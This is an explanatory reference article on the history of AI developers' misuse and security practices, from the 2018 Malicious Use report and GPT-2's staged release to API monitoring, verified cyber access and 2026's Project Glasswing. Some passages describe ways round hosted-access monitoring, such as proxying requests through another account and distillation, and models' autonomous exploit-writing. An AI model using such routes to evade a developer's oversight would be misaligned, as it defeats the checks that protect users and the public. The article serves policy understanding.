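# How AI developers came to manage misuse and security risk

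## Misuse and security risk in AI research before 2019

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now try to keep people from abusing or stealing their systems. They test new models for dangerous abilities, limit who may use them, investigate abuse, guard the model files and publish rules for deciding what to release. The law requires some of these steps. *Misuse risk* is the risk that someone deliberately uses an AI model to cause harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack, commit fraud or make a weapon. *Security risk* is the risk that someone steals, tampers with or breaks into a developer's models, data or systems.

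Until about 2018, few AI researchers treated misuse or security risk as part of their job. Most published what they built and left others to deal with its misuse.

### Models, weights and releases

A modern AI model is usually a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many connected units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the model better at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A large model has millions or billions of weights. Anyone who has the weights and the code that defines the network's structure can run the model and alter it.

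Releasing a model means letting other people have it or use it. A laboratory can describe its method in a paper, publish the training code as well, or post the trained weights for anyone to download. It can also keep the weights on its own servers and answer users' requests from there, which is called hosted access and lets the laboratory refuse users. A laboratory cannot recall weights it has posted, because everyone who downloaded them has a copy.

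Harm can come from misuse, a security breach or an accident, and the distinction depends largely on intent. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a case of misuse from late 2017, when many "deepfakes" began to appear on the forum Reddit. These were videos, many of them pornographic, in which an algorithm had swapped one person's face for another's. A security breach would be the theft of the pictures a social network uses to train its face recognition. Accidents happen without ill will, as when Google's photo service labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas in 2015. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, discussed that case in a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute (2016) and asked who should be legally liable when neither the company nor its programmers meant any harm.

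The categories partly overlap. For example, a thief who steals a model's weights may then misuse the model. People also disagree about whether a government's use of AI for surveillance counts as misuse, which is a political judgement.

### Open publication as the norm

AI research in the 2010s centered on conferences. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, describes a publication process that did not consider possible harm to society. Researchers wrote up an experiment in about eight pages and submitted it to one of a few prestigious conferences, such as NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, where other researchers reviewed it for scientific merit. They also put their code online, usually on the software site GitHub. If training a model had taken weeks of computing and thousands of dollars, their colleagues expected them to post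 its weights too.

Researchers had good reasons to share their work, since sharing let other scientists check a result and build on it without starting again. Publishing also helped their careers, because universities and companies considered conference papers when hiring and promoting. Corporate laboratories published much as university departments did, and as late as 2020 Google had more papers at NeurIPS than any university group. There were exceptions to the norm, and Google and Facebook kept some of their training data private. Brundage and colleagues note that when AI researchers withheld something, the usual reason was intellectual property, such as the fear that a rival would publish a follow-up result first.

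Shevlane analyses the system using a concept from Stephen Hilgartner, a sociologist who studied the Human Genome Project. A "knowledge-control regime" is a legal or informal arrangement that "allocates entitlements and burdens pertaining to knowledge". Examples include patents, military classification and the confidentiality between therapist and patient. Each determines who may see, use, change or pass on a piece of knowledge, and who owes what to whom. By this definition, open publication is also a regime. It gave authors the right to be cited but took away nearly every other form of control, so an author who disliked what somebody did with a published method could not object through the conference.

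### Why nobody answered for abuse

According to Shevlane, this regime left no one responsible for abuse, even though no one acted in bad faith. Researchers who posted their models online could know nothing about how the models were used, whereas selling them to particular customers would soon have forced the researchers to ask who the customers were and what they wanted.

The way AI research was done had a similar effect. Capabilities grew through thousands of short papers, each a small improvement on the last, so one could rarely say that a single paper had made an abuse possible. The people able to build a given system were spread across many universities and companies with no obligations to one another, so if one group withheld its work, another could still publish. Physicists had faced the same problem in 1939, when a group at Columbia University, worried about a Nazi atomic bomb, agreed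 to register papers on nuclear fission with a journal but delay printing them. A French team published the key result anyway.

Shevlane bases this account on 42 interviews with 37 people, most of them AI researchers, and on thousands of tweets and public documents. Some interviewees thought that knowledge is good for society on balance, and counted trained models as knowledge. Others thought the responsibility for preventing misuse lay elsewhere. One American researcher said the way to deal with misuse was to stop the use itself, which only policy could do. A doctoral student in Canada expected his work to do harm but thought someone else would do the same work if he did not. When Shevlane asked a few researchers how much of AI research could help with surveillance, one said more than half and another said "all of it, probably".

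The interviews are limited evidence about the 2010s. They took place between 2019 and 2021, when people were already challenging the norm, and most of the researchers Shevlane emailed never replied. Those who did were probably more interested in risk and publication than their colleagues, which suggests that the field as a whole gave the matter even less thought than the interviews indicate. The structural part of the argument depends less on the interviews, since anyone can check how the conferences worked.

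The researchers who said that government should deal with misuse had a case, since a state can punish fraudsters in a way that computer scientists cannot. But governments at the time were not regulating what AI researchers published, so nobody carried out the duty that researchers passed on to the state. When deepfakes spread in 2017, the owners of the websites where they appeared took action. After heavy press coverage, Reddit and other sites, some of them pornographic, began to remove the videos and curb discussion of the technique, but by then the tool was already in circulation.

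Some people thought openness itself would protect against misuse. Elon Musk, a founder of the research laboratory OpenAI, argued in a 2015 interview that the best defence was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could hold all the power. The worry about concentrated power was serious, and it came back whenever anyone proposed restrictions. The argument is weaker against ordinary crime, because it depends on people being able to use a tool to defend themselves against others who have it. That may be true for software flaws, which a defender can find and repair, but it is hard to see how it helps a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video.

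### The first warnings

In the mid-2010s, people who worried about AI worried mostly about accidents. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine far more intelligent than its makers might pursue goals they never intended, and much early safety research tried to prevent that. Ian Goodfellow, a prominent AI researcher, objected to this emphasis in a Quora answer in August 2016. He wrote that the most important issue in AI safety was "malicious use of AI by human beings". Because different people control AI and their goals conflict, he argued, some AI will work against somebody even if it does exactly what its owner wants. As an example from the time, he gave programs that break the puzzles websites use to tell people from machines. He thought targeted assassination by AI would differ from this only in degree.

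Shevlane found no earlier use of the phrase "malicious use of AI", though people were already discussing the idea. Two months before, the World Economic Forum's *These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine* (2016) had named militaries, governments, corporations and hackers as likely makers of harmful AI.

In February 2017 Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held a two-day workshop in Oxford called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Specialists in computer security, AI and robotics gave talks on neglected dangers, and the participants then worked through possible attacks and defences. On the second day a smaller group voted on which defences looked useful and feasible. On 21 February 2018 the organisers and 24 co-authors published *The Malicious Use of Artificial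 Intelligence*. Many of the authors were academics at Oxford and Cambridge. Three worked at OpenAI, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who later helped found the AI company Anthropic. Staff from Google, its sister company DeepMind and Microsoft had attended the workshop, but no author listed any of these companies as an affiliation.

Brundage and colleagues limited themselves to technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They mainly argued that AI could reduce the skilled labour an attack requires. A criminal who wants to trick people into giving up a password can send one crude message to millions, or can study a single victim and write a convincing message that appears to come from a friend. The tailored message works better but takes skilled labour, so few people receive one. Software that did the research and writing would let criminals send tailored messages to many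 people at once. More people could then carry out such attacks, more often, and against victims who had not been worth the trouble before.

They applied this reasoning to three domains. *Digital security* covers hacking and fraud, including impersonation with a synthetic voice. *Physical security* covers attacks with drones and other machines, and attacks that make machines such as self-driving cars fail. *Political security* covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. Their work was a reasoned forecast based on few recorded cases, and most of the scenarios were invented, including one in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry. They also acknowledged that they disagreed with one another on many points.

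The 2018 report "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four nonbinding recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent malicious use. Researchers should let the possibility of misuse influence what they work on, and should warn the people concerned when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should adopt good practices from disciplines with longer experience of technology that can be used for good or harm. The discussion should also include a wider range of people, from civil society to national security.

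"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, left open whether researchers should sometimes withhold or delay results for security reasons. It listed arrangements worth studying, including assessing risk before publication and sharing sensitive work only with organisations that met certain standards. Another was hosted access, which the report called central access licensing. Customers use a model through the provider's servers, under terms that forbid abuse and with limits on how fast they can send requests. The report also acknowledged objections. Withholding results slows honest research, a determined state can steal the code, and some workshop participants regarded the power of whoever runs the servers as the greatest danger. The report also warned companies against citing misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy.

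### What the 2018 report borrowed

Most of the practical ideas came from computer security. One was red teaming, also used by militaries, in which a group of experts deliberately attacks its own organisation's systems to find weak points. AI developers would later do this to language models. Brundage and colleagues also considered responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the manufacturer privately and publishes only after the manufacturer has had time to fix it. This practice did not fit AI perfectly, and they asked what the equivalent of a software patch would be for a model.

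They took biology as an example of a field that had openly debated dangerous results. Biologists had argued over how much to publish about "gain-of-function" experiments, which make an organism more dangerous in order to understand the threat it poses. At the 1975 Asilomar conference in California, scientists had promoted a moratorium on certain recombinant DNA experiments while they worked out methods of containment. Cryptography served as a warning because governments had tried to restrict its export with poor results, and AI is also software that runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses.

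Older fields such as biology and computer security had public bodies that helped manage these risks. In 2011, Shevlane recounts, a US federal advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on how to make bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the government backed the recommendation. After a graduate student's program disrupted the early internet in 1988, a defence agency paid for a centre to coordinate the response to such attacks. No public body had a comparable role in AI publishing, so any practice borrowed from these fields would depend on laboratories choosing to adopt it.

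### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI was the first prominent laboratory to say publicly that it might publish less. In the spring of 2018 it issued a Charter setting out its principles. Clark (2018) attached the Charter to his testimony to the United States Congress on 18 April and said that it governed OpenAI's approach to its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Willison found that OpenAI also cut a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its mission statement that year.

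The clause was a reversal for an organisation founded on Musk's argument for openness, but it is a forecast and commits OpenAI to very little. It does not specify which results are too dangerous to publish, who decides, or on what evidence. One OpenAI employee who had helped to write the February report later told Shevlane that "talk is cheap" on publication norms. OpenAI first acted on the clause in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. The Charter on OpenAI's website still included the clause in June 2026.

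### Five signs of an institutionalised practice

In this reference, a practice is *institutionalised* if it no longer depends on the particular people who care about it. This criterion, which does not come from the sources cited, distinguishes a working safeguard from a sentence in a charter. There are five signs that a practice meets it. The practice has written rules that a newcomer could apply. Permanent staff are responsible for it. Tests take place regularly, not only after a scandal. The people responsible can delay or stop the release of a product that others in the company want to sell. Finally, somebody outside the company checks the work.

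Peer review at AI conferences in 2018 would have done well by this standard. It had written rules, a fixed calendar, reviewers from other institutions and the power to reject a paper, but it examined only scientific merit. OpenAI's one-sentence forecast was the closest thing to a written rule on misuse at a leading laboratory.

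## Deciding what research and models to publish

OpenAI first acted on its Charter with GPT-2, a language model it built during 2018. In February 2019 the company published a small version and withheld the larger ones, then released them one at a time over the next nine months. In a *staged release* like this, a developer publishes progressively larger or more capable versions of a model while watching for harm.

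### Why OpenAI held GPT-2 back

GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, so it could continue a few lines typed by a user, adding one likely word after another. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of writing from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, compared with 117 million in OpenAI's previous model, GPT, and 345 million in Google's BERT, from 2018. In OpenAI's showcase example, the opening lines described a herd of English-speaking unicorns found in the Andes. GPT-2 continued in the style of a news story and gave the biologist who found them a plausible name and university. Many samples were less coherent, and getting a good one often took several tries.

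Shevlane reconstructed OpenAI's decision about how to release GPT-2 from interviews with its staff. Employees usually tried out a new system for some time before the company decided how to release it. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled colleagues wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text" and whether to worry about it. Most were unsure, but some told Cameron not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. People still remembered the recent misinformation on Facebook, and GPT-2 wrote fluent stories about things that had never happened, improving as training went on. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used it to generate fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron shared samples with colleagues, noting which had come out on the first attempt, and they grew more alarmed.

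Staff also wanted to set a precedent. Cameron argued that AI was improving so fast that laboratories had to start changing their publishing habits while doing so "will seem like a big joke", or they would not be ready when it mattered. A second member of the policy team also told Shevlane that the decision was partly symbolic. This makes the GPT-2 decision harder to judge, because it may have been useful practice even if the model was harmless.

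Google's work added time pressure. On 29 January 2019, Google researchers wrote about Transformer-XL, a design related to GPT-2's, and listed writing long, realistic articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI expected Google to publish in the ordinary way. Once another laboratory released a comparable model, OpenAI would have nothing left to withhold and would lose the chance to frame the public discussion.

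### The stages of the release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a paper, some of its code and the smallest of four models. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. At that point the partial release looked permanent. In May OpenAI introduced the term "staged release", explaining that people needed time to study each model and its effects before the next one came out.

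| Release date | Weights, as first announced | Weights, corrected count |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February 2019 | 117 million | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 345 million | 355 million |
| 20 August 2019 | 762 million | 774 million |
| 5 November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 1.56 billion |

The laboratory observes what people do with a weaker model, collects research on it, and uses both to decide whether to release the next one. OpenAI also gave four universities early access to larger versions so they could study the risks.

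The licence did little to prevent misuse. OpenAI took a standard open-source licence and added a line asking people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label its output, but didn't define "responsibly". Shevlane knows of no attempt to enforce it. An OpenAI employee told him that licences are of no practical use against, for example, an authoritarian government.

### Picking out a dangerous capability

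A laboratory that wants to release a model in stages must find something risky that the model can do and that people cannot already do with other models. Shevlane calls this the identification problem. GPT-2 was an unusually good candidate for staged release because no earlier model had written such coherent text, but the case was still open to dispute, since AI advances in small steps. One researcher noted on Twitter that GPT-2 beat the previous best score for predicting words in Wikipedia articles by 0.8 points, and sarcastically concluded that this made it dangerous.

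Focusing on what is new about a model also narrows the list of risks that developers consider. OpenAI concentrated on fake text because GPT-2 was clearly better at writing it than other models. Governments could also use language models to sort and search intercepted messages, but BERT did that about as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference to surveillance. A danger that grows gradually, as many laboratories each contribute a little, may therefore never lead to a staged release.

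### Getting other laboratories to wait

Staged release also depends on restraint by everyone else who could build the model. When OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 in 2019, many others could have built it, and OpenAI had no authority over them. Estimates of the cost of replicating the full model ranged from about $25,000 to $50,000, which many university groups could afford.

Some groups cooperated. In May 2019 researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model as large as GPT-2 that they had trained to write fake news because they thought a good generator would also make a good detector. They first shared the largest version only with researchers who applied for it. In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced GPT-2 with free computing time from Google and would publish the result, but he decided against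 publishing after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. His copy turned out to be weaker than the original.

By the time OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November, anybody could download a similar model. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-weight model, arguing that anyone with modest means could do the same. The software company Salesforce released a slightly larger one in September.

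Shevlane estimates that OpenAI's policy delayed release by four to seven months. OpenAI achieved this modest delay partly by persuading Leahy, who was under no obligation to listen. The delay would have been longer if the model had cost more to copy. Later models did cost far more, which gave their developers more control over who could have them.

### Critics, replies and the results of monitoring

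Many AI researchers disliked the decision, and some regarded it as a publicity stunt. Shevlane observes that a laboratory that calls its own work dangerously new is also advertising it, and university researchers already resented how companies promoted their papers. One researcher blogged that GPT-2 was ordinary mainstream work and that OpenAI seemed to think itself special. OpenAI had claimed only limited certainty, and Cameron told Shevlane that staff had expected the reception to be awful. The decision did bring OpenAI a great deal of attention, but whether staged release was sensible does not depend on OpenAI's motives.

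The more serious charge was that withholding the model was futile, because others could train the same one within months. OpenAI answered that it had only ever meant to delay the release, so that people could study the smaller versions and AI researchers could start working out publication norms before they had a more dangerous model. The replications of August 2019 confirmed the critics' prediction. They do not refute OpenAI's answer, but they show that withholding the model could gain only months.

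A third group objected that OpenAI had shut out the people who could assess the danger. Researchers learn about a model by examining it directly, and they considered themselves well placed to find its risks. OpenAI had to choose between giving them access and limiting the model's spread, and it mostly chose to limit the spread. The university partnerships partly addressed the objection, but OpenAI still decided which outsiders could examine its work.

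When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and for phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into handing over a password, but OpenAI had not found anyone doing it. Its partners' research was less reassuring. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the 774-million-weight version. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

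The lack of observed misuse is weak evidence that none occurred, because OpenAI could not see what people did with a downloaded model. It could read forums and talk to other organisations, but a competent propagandist would have kept their use of the model secret. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI instead withheld the weights and offered access through an API, which let it see what users were doing.

### Ethics rules at conferences

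In 2020 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference tried to make thousands of researchers consider the consequences of their work by requiring every paper to include a broader-impact statement. The statement had to cover the work's ethical aspects and its possible effects on society, good and bad. It did not count towards the page limit. Reviewers checked whether it was adequate, but their judgement did not affect the paper's score.

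Troubling papers went through a separate ethics review. If a reviewer flagged a paper on ethical grounds and the senior reviewers agreed, specialists in ethics assessed it. The organisers could then reject it even if the science was good.

Rejecting papers was a weak way to prevent misuse. Authors commonly post a paper on a public website while the conference is still considering it, and the conferences tolerate this, as Shevlane notes. By the time a reviewer objects, anyone who wants to misuse the work may already have it, so rejection denies the author a publication credit without keeping the work out of circulation. Rejection also comes after the research is finished, and a conference cannot easily order the measures that might help, such as releasing a model in stages or offering it only through a server.

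It was also hard to say when a rejection would be fair. Most AI papers describe a general method, and the harm, if any, comes from applications that other people build years later. A technique for recognising objects in photographs can serve a hospital or a secret police force, and a paper on the technique gives a reviewer little basis for predicting which. Authors also had an incentive to be vague, because writing frankly about abuse gave reviewers a reason to flag the paper.

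In 2021, after one year, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist on which authors say whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society. Ethics review continued, and later versions of the checklist included a question about safeguards for models or datasets with a high risk of misuse. NeurIPS has written rules and regular outside review, which OpenAI lacked in 2019, but it has no power over whether developers release a dangerous model.

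### The cryptographic findings of 2026

In 2026 AI companies again had to decide whether to withhold research, this time on *cryptography*, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent a message. Risky research is easier to identify in this field because cryptographers can usually work out whether a new attack threatens a system that people use, and how much computing the attack would take.

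At first Anthropic published the cryptographic weaknesses it found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which it posted on 28 July, describes two attacks its researchers found using the model Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme. The other worked against a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected a system in use, so publishing them carried little risk.

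The next case, a new quantum attack found by an Anthropic model, called for more care. Governments and companies are moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods meant to resist future quantum computers. Much of it relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack applies to some lattice problems with extra algebraic structure, the type behind several standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 16 November Anthropic showed the results to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which advises researchers on how to disclose a discovery and whom to warn. The group's 21 members serve in a personal capacity, according to GeekRadar's *Why 21 cryptographers put their names on a disclosure group* (2026). Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that Anthropic also informed the US government.

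Anthropic published the results on 30 November, and the group released its own review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the same day. The cryptographers explained that the attack matters in theory because it means that scaling up the standards in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than people had believed. Against the current standards, the attack needs far more computation than earlier ones. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions. The group advised everyone to continue the move to post-quantum methods.

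Anthropic and OpenAI handled another set of discoveries very differently. On 5 December, they announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. Both were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

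This is close to the responsible disclosure that computer security experts practise, but a mathematical weakness can't be patched quickly because engineers must replace the method in every product that relies on it. When NIST retired the older algorithm SHA-1 in 2022, it set a target of replacing it by the end of 2030, according to GeekRadar. An executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems in the first half of 2027. Few people would expect several companies and a government to keep a shared secret until 2035, so withholding the details can only give organizations more time to move.

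Partial disclosure also caused confusion. On 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up the change. The agency and two other government bodies mentioned the companies' discoveries without naming the affected methods, and said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Cryptocurrencies fell sharply. A US official felt obliged to tell the public that nobody was draining bank accounts and that there was no need to hoard food.

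### Pausing research or only withholding results

The NSA reportedly wanted to restrict the research as well as the results. On 3 December *The New York Times*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their work on cryptography. Any further research was to stay with a small team in close contact with the agency, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Three days later, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reported that the administration had requested a pause, and said it was unclear whether every company had complied. The companies' joint statement did not mention a pause. By 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so it remains uncertain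 exactly what the agency asked for.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued against slowing discovery (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She accepted that researchers should take care over how they disclose a discovery that threatens systems in use, particularly while others assess it and prepare a defence. But she argued that people trust a cipher because many experts have tried and failed to break it, so less research would give everyone less reason for trust. She added that no one can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, and that adversaries may find the same weakness on their own. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their joint statement.

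Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her claim about rediscovery. But her argument does not fully address a worry that VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, that China could steal the companies' work. Developing an attack creates something to steal, such as a written proof on a company's server. The case for continuing the research therefore depends partly on how well the companies guard the results.

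Her argument also counts against prolonged secrecy. Open review is part of what makes a cipher trustworthy, and outside cryptographers cannot review an attack they have not seen. On 30 November, CIRG had urged AI companies to share what they tried, which systems withstood their attempts and how much effort they spent on each. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed none of this information about the weaknesses they withheld.

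## Controlling who can use a model

In 2020 OpenAI stopped releasing the weights of its best language model. It kept GPT-3's 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 had, on its own servers. Customers sent text to GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another, and got its continuation back. Hosted access lets a developer choose its users, watch what they do and cut them off. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were using it to give selected people access to model abilities that they withheld from everyone else.

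### How the GPT-3 API worked

OpenAI opened the API in June 2020 as its first commercial product. People applied for an account and joined a waiting list, which OpenAI dropped in November 2021 for users in approved countries. A company that wanted to build GPT-3 into a product needed a second approval before launch. According to Shevlane, OpenAI staff checked each proposed product against written rules, which banned political applications, automatic posting on social media and uses in sensitive settings such as psychiatry or credit checks. Staff also rejected products that were too open-ended, because an app that merely passed requests on to GPT-3 would let its users escape the rules. Sometimes they asked for changes, such as requiring users to log in, and after the launch they might get test accounts and try to misuse the product.

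Each account had a usage quota, which the user could apply to raise. Quotas limited large-scale abuse and made the model harder to copy. A rival can train its own model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. GPT-3's answers suited this well because the API also showed the probabilities of other possible next words. By default, OpenAI showed only the five most likely words, presumably to make distillation harder.

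By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing an average of 4.5 billion words a day, far more than staff could read, so OpenAI used software to look for banned uses. In April 2021 OpenAI found that some players of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked the game's makers to add a filter. Some players objected that the filter invaded their privacy and flagged innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

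### What the API allowed that staged release did not

With GPT-2, OpenAI could only decide when to release each size of model. The smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, so withholding the largest one limited harmless uses as well as harmful ones. Through the API, OpenAI could offer its strongest model immediately while permitting some uses and forbidding others. It could also ban a use that later turned out to be harmful, because nobody outside the company except Microsoft, its main investor, had a copy of the model.

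Finer control also changed which risks OpenAI considered. Under its GPT-3 rules, risky uses included medical diagnosis, sorting tweets by political sentiment and extracting personal details from data. GPT-2 could probably have done much of this too, but OpenAI hardly discussed such uses in 2019, when it had no way to stop them. Shevlane argues that developers mostly pay attention to the risks they can do something about.

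Reversing a decision was harder in practice than it was technically, because banning an established use hurts paying customers. Monitoring also missed some deceptive uses. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, got a doctoral student with access to run his requests, and for two weeks he posted GPT-3's self-help essays online as if a person had written them. One reached the top of the technology forum Hacker News. OpenAI did not intervene, and Porr stopped by choice. Nothing in the essays was suspicious, because the deception lay in where he posted them. Another researcher told Shevlane that it would be easy to pose as a scholar of fake news and use the same account to run a fake news factory.

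### Safety or sales

OpenAI had a commercial reason for the API as well as a safety reason. According to Cameron, the senior employee who had worried about GPT-2, the API began around January 2020 as an internal tool, because staff learned more about the large models when more people there tried them. Colleagues soon realised it might sell. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, and Cameron admitted to "a slight incentive to try and make some money". Another employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, described the API as "unfinished business from GPT-2".

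OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 through an API is weak evidence that it was concerned about misuse, because other companies already sold AI this way and few customers had the hardware to run such a large model. The review of customers' products is better evidence, since it took staff time and turned away business, and Robin believed that few companies with APIs did anything similar. The quotas are ambiguous evidence because they both protected OpenAI's property and slowed abuse. Two competitors, Cohere and AI21 Labs, soon sold access under very similar rules, and AI21's terms of use often linked the company's own name to OpenAI's Charter by mistake.

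These controls depended on people being unable to get an equally good model elsewhere. The cost of training GPT-3 deterred imitators, but Cameron called OpenAI's lead "tiny", "a year, at best". Robin worried that a freely available equivalent would undercut OpenAI's rules, particularly among the least scrupulous users.

### Researchers' complaints

Academics could use GPT-3 but had no access to its weights or to the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer, which researchers need to explain how a model works. Connor Leahy, who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, told Shevlane that "99.9%" of what was interesting about GPT-3 lay in those intermediate steps. OpenAI also did not publish the training data, so outsiders could not be sure whether an impressive answer was new or copied from a web page. Quotas forced some researchers to ration their experiments. The company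 Hugging Face organised the BigScience project to train a large open model, partly because GPT-3 was closed to many academics.

For other research, the API was an improvement. OpenAI gave free access to groups at more than 15 universities, one of which briefly became its third-largest user, without having to trust any of them with the weights. Many of these groups could not have run the model themselves. Leahy estimated that suitable hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Outsiders also learned things that OpenAI had missed, and got GPT-3 to write much better computer code than OpenAI's own staff had. Hosted access therefore suited people who wanted to measure a model's behavior, but it largely shut out those who wanted to explain that behavior.

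### Access by verified identity

The GPT-3 rules sorted requests by purpose, which is especially hard in cybersecurity. Someone who asks a model to find the flaws in a program may want to repair them or to break in, and the request reads the same either way. Blocking it deprives defenders of a useful tool, but allowing it gives attackers the same tool. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by checking who the user was and relaxing some safeguards for people who could prove that they worked in security.

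In February 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that it described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). According to Willison (2026), individuals could prove their identity by photographing a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, checked. The strongest tools required a separate application. Even approved users were not allowed to use the models to steal data, spread malicious software or test systems without permission.

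In May OpenAI published examples of what each level unlocked, in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). In one, a user asked for code that exploits a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Running such code is a normal way to check that a repair works. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that looks for affected versions. For a verified defender, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but it refused to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a small group protecting critical infrastructure, built a tool to do so.

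### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic began with a far smaller group of users. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human guidance.

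Anthropic described three examples of security flaws that the software's makers had since repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

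Anthropic did not put Mythos Preview on general sale. It said it still needed safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. Meanwhile, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that could fix important software before attackers had a similar model. The launch partners were Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom, the network company Cisco, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

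Withholding a model as too dangerous also advertises it, as critics said of GPT-2. Glasswing also gave Anthropic a foothold with some of the largest technology companies. But Anthropic had much stronger safety reasons for withholding its model than OpenAI had in 2019, because it could point to specific flaws that other organisations had since repaired.

On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare companies (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations*, 2026). In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards robust enough for a general release. A week later it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for a wider market. An export-control order, which Lawfare described in October, then kept Anthropic's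 two most advanced models off the market until 1 July. By October the successor, Fable 5.1, was generally available with safeguards that blocked most cybersecurity work. Anthropic had evidently decided that it could sell the model widely if it blocked most cyber uses, even though this meant refusing many honest users.

### The three-tier Cyber Verification Program

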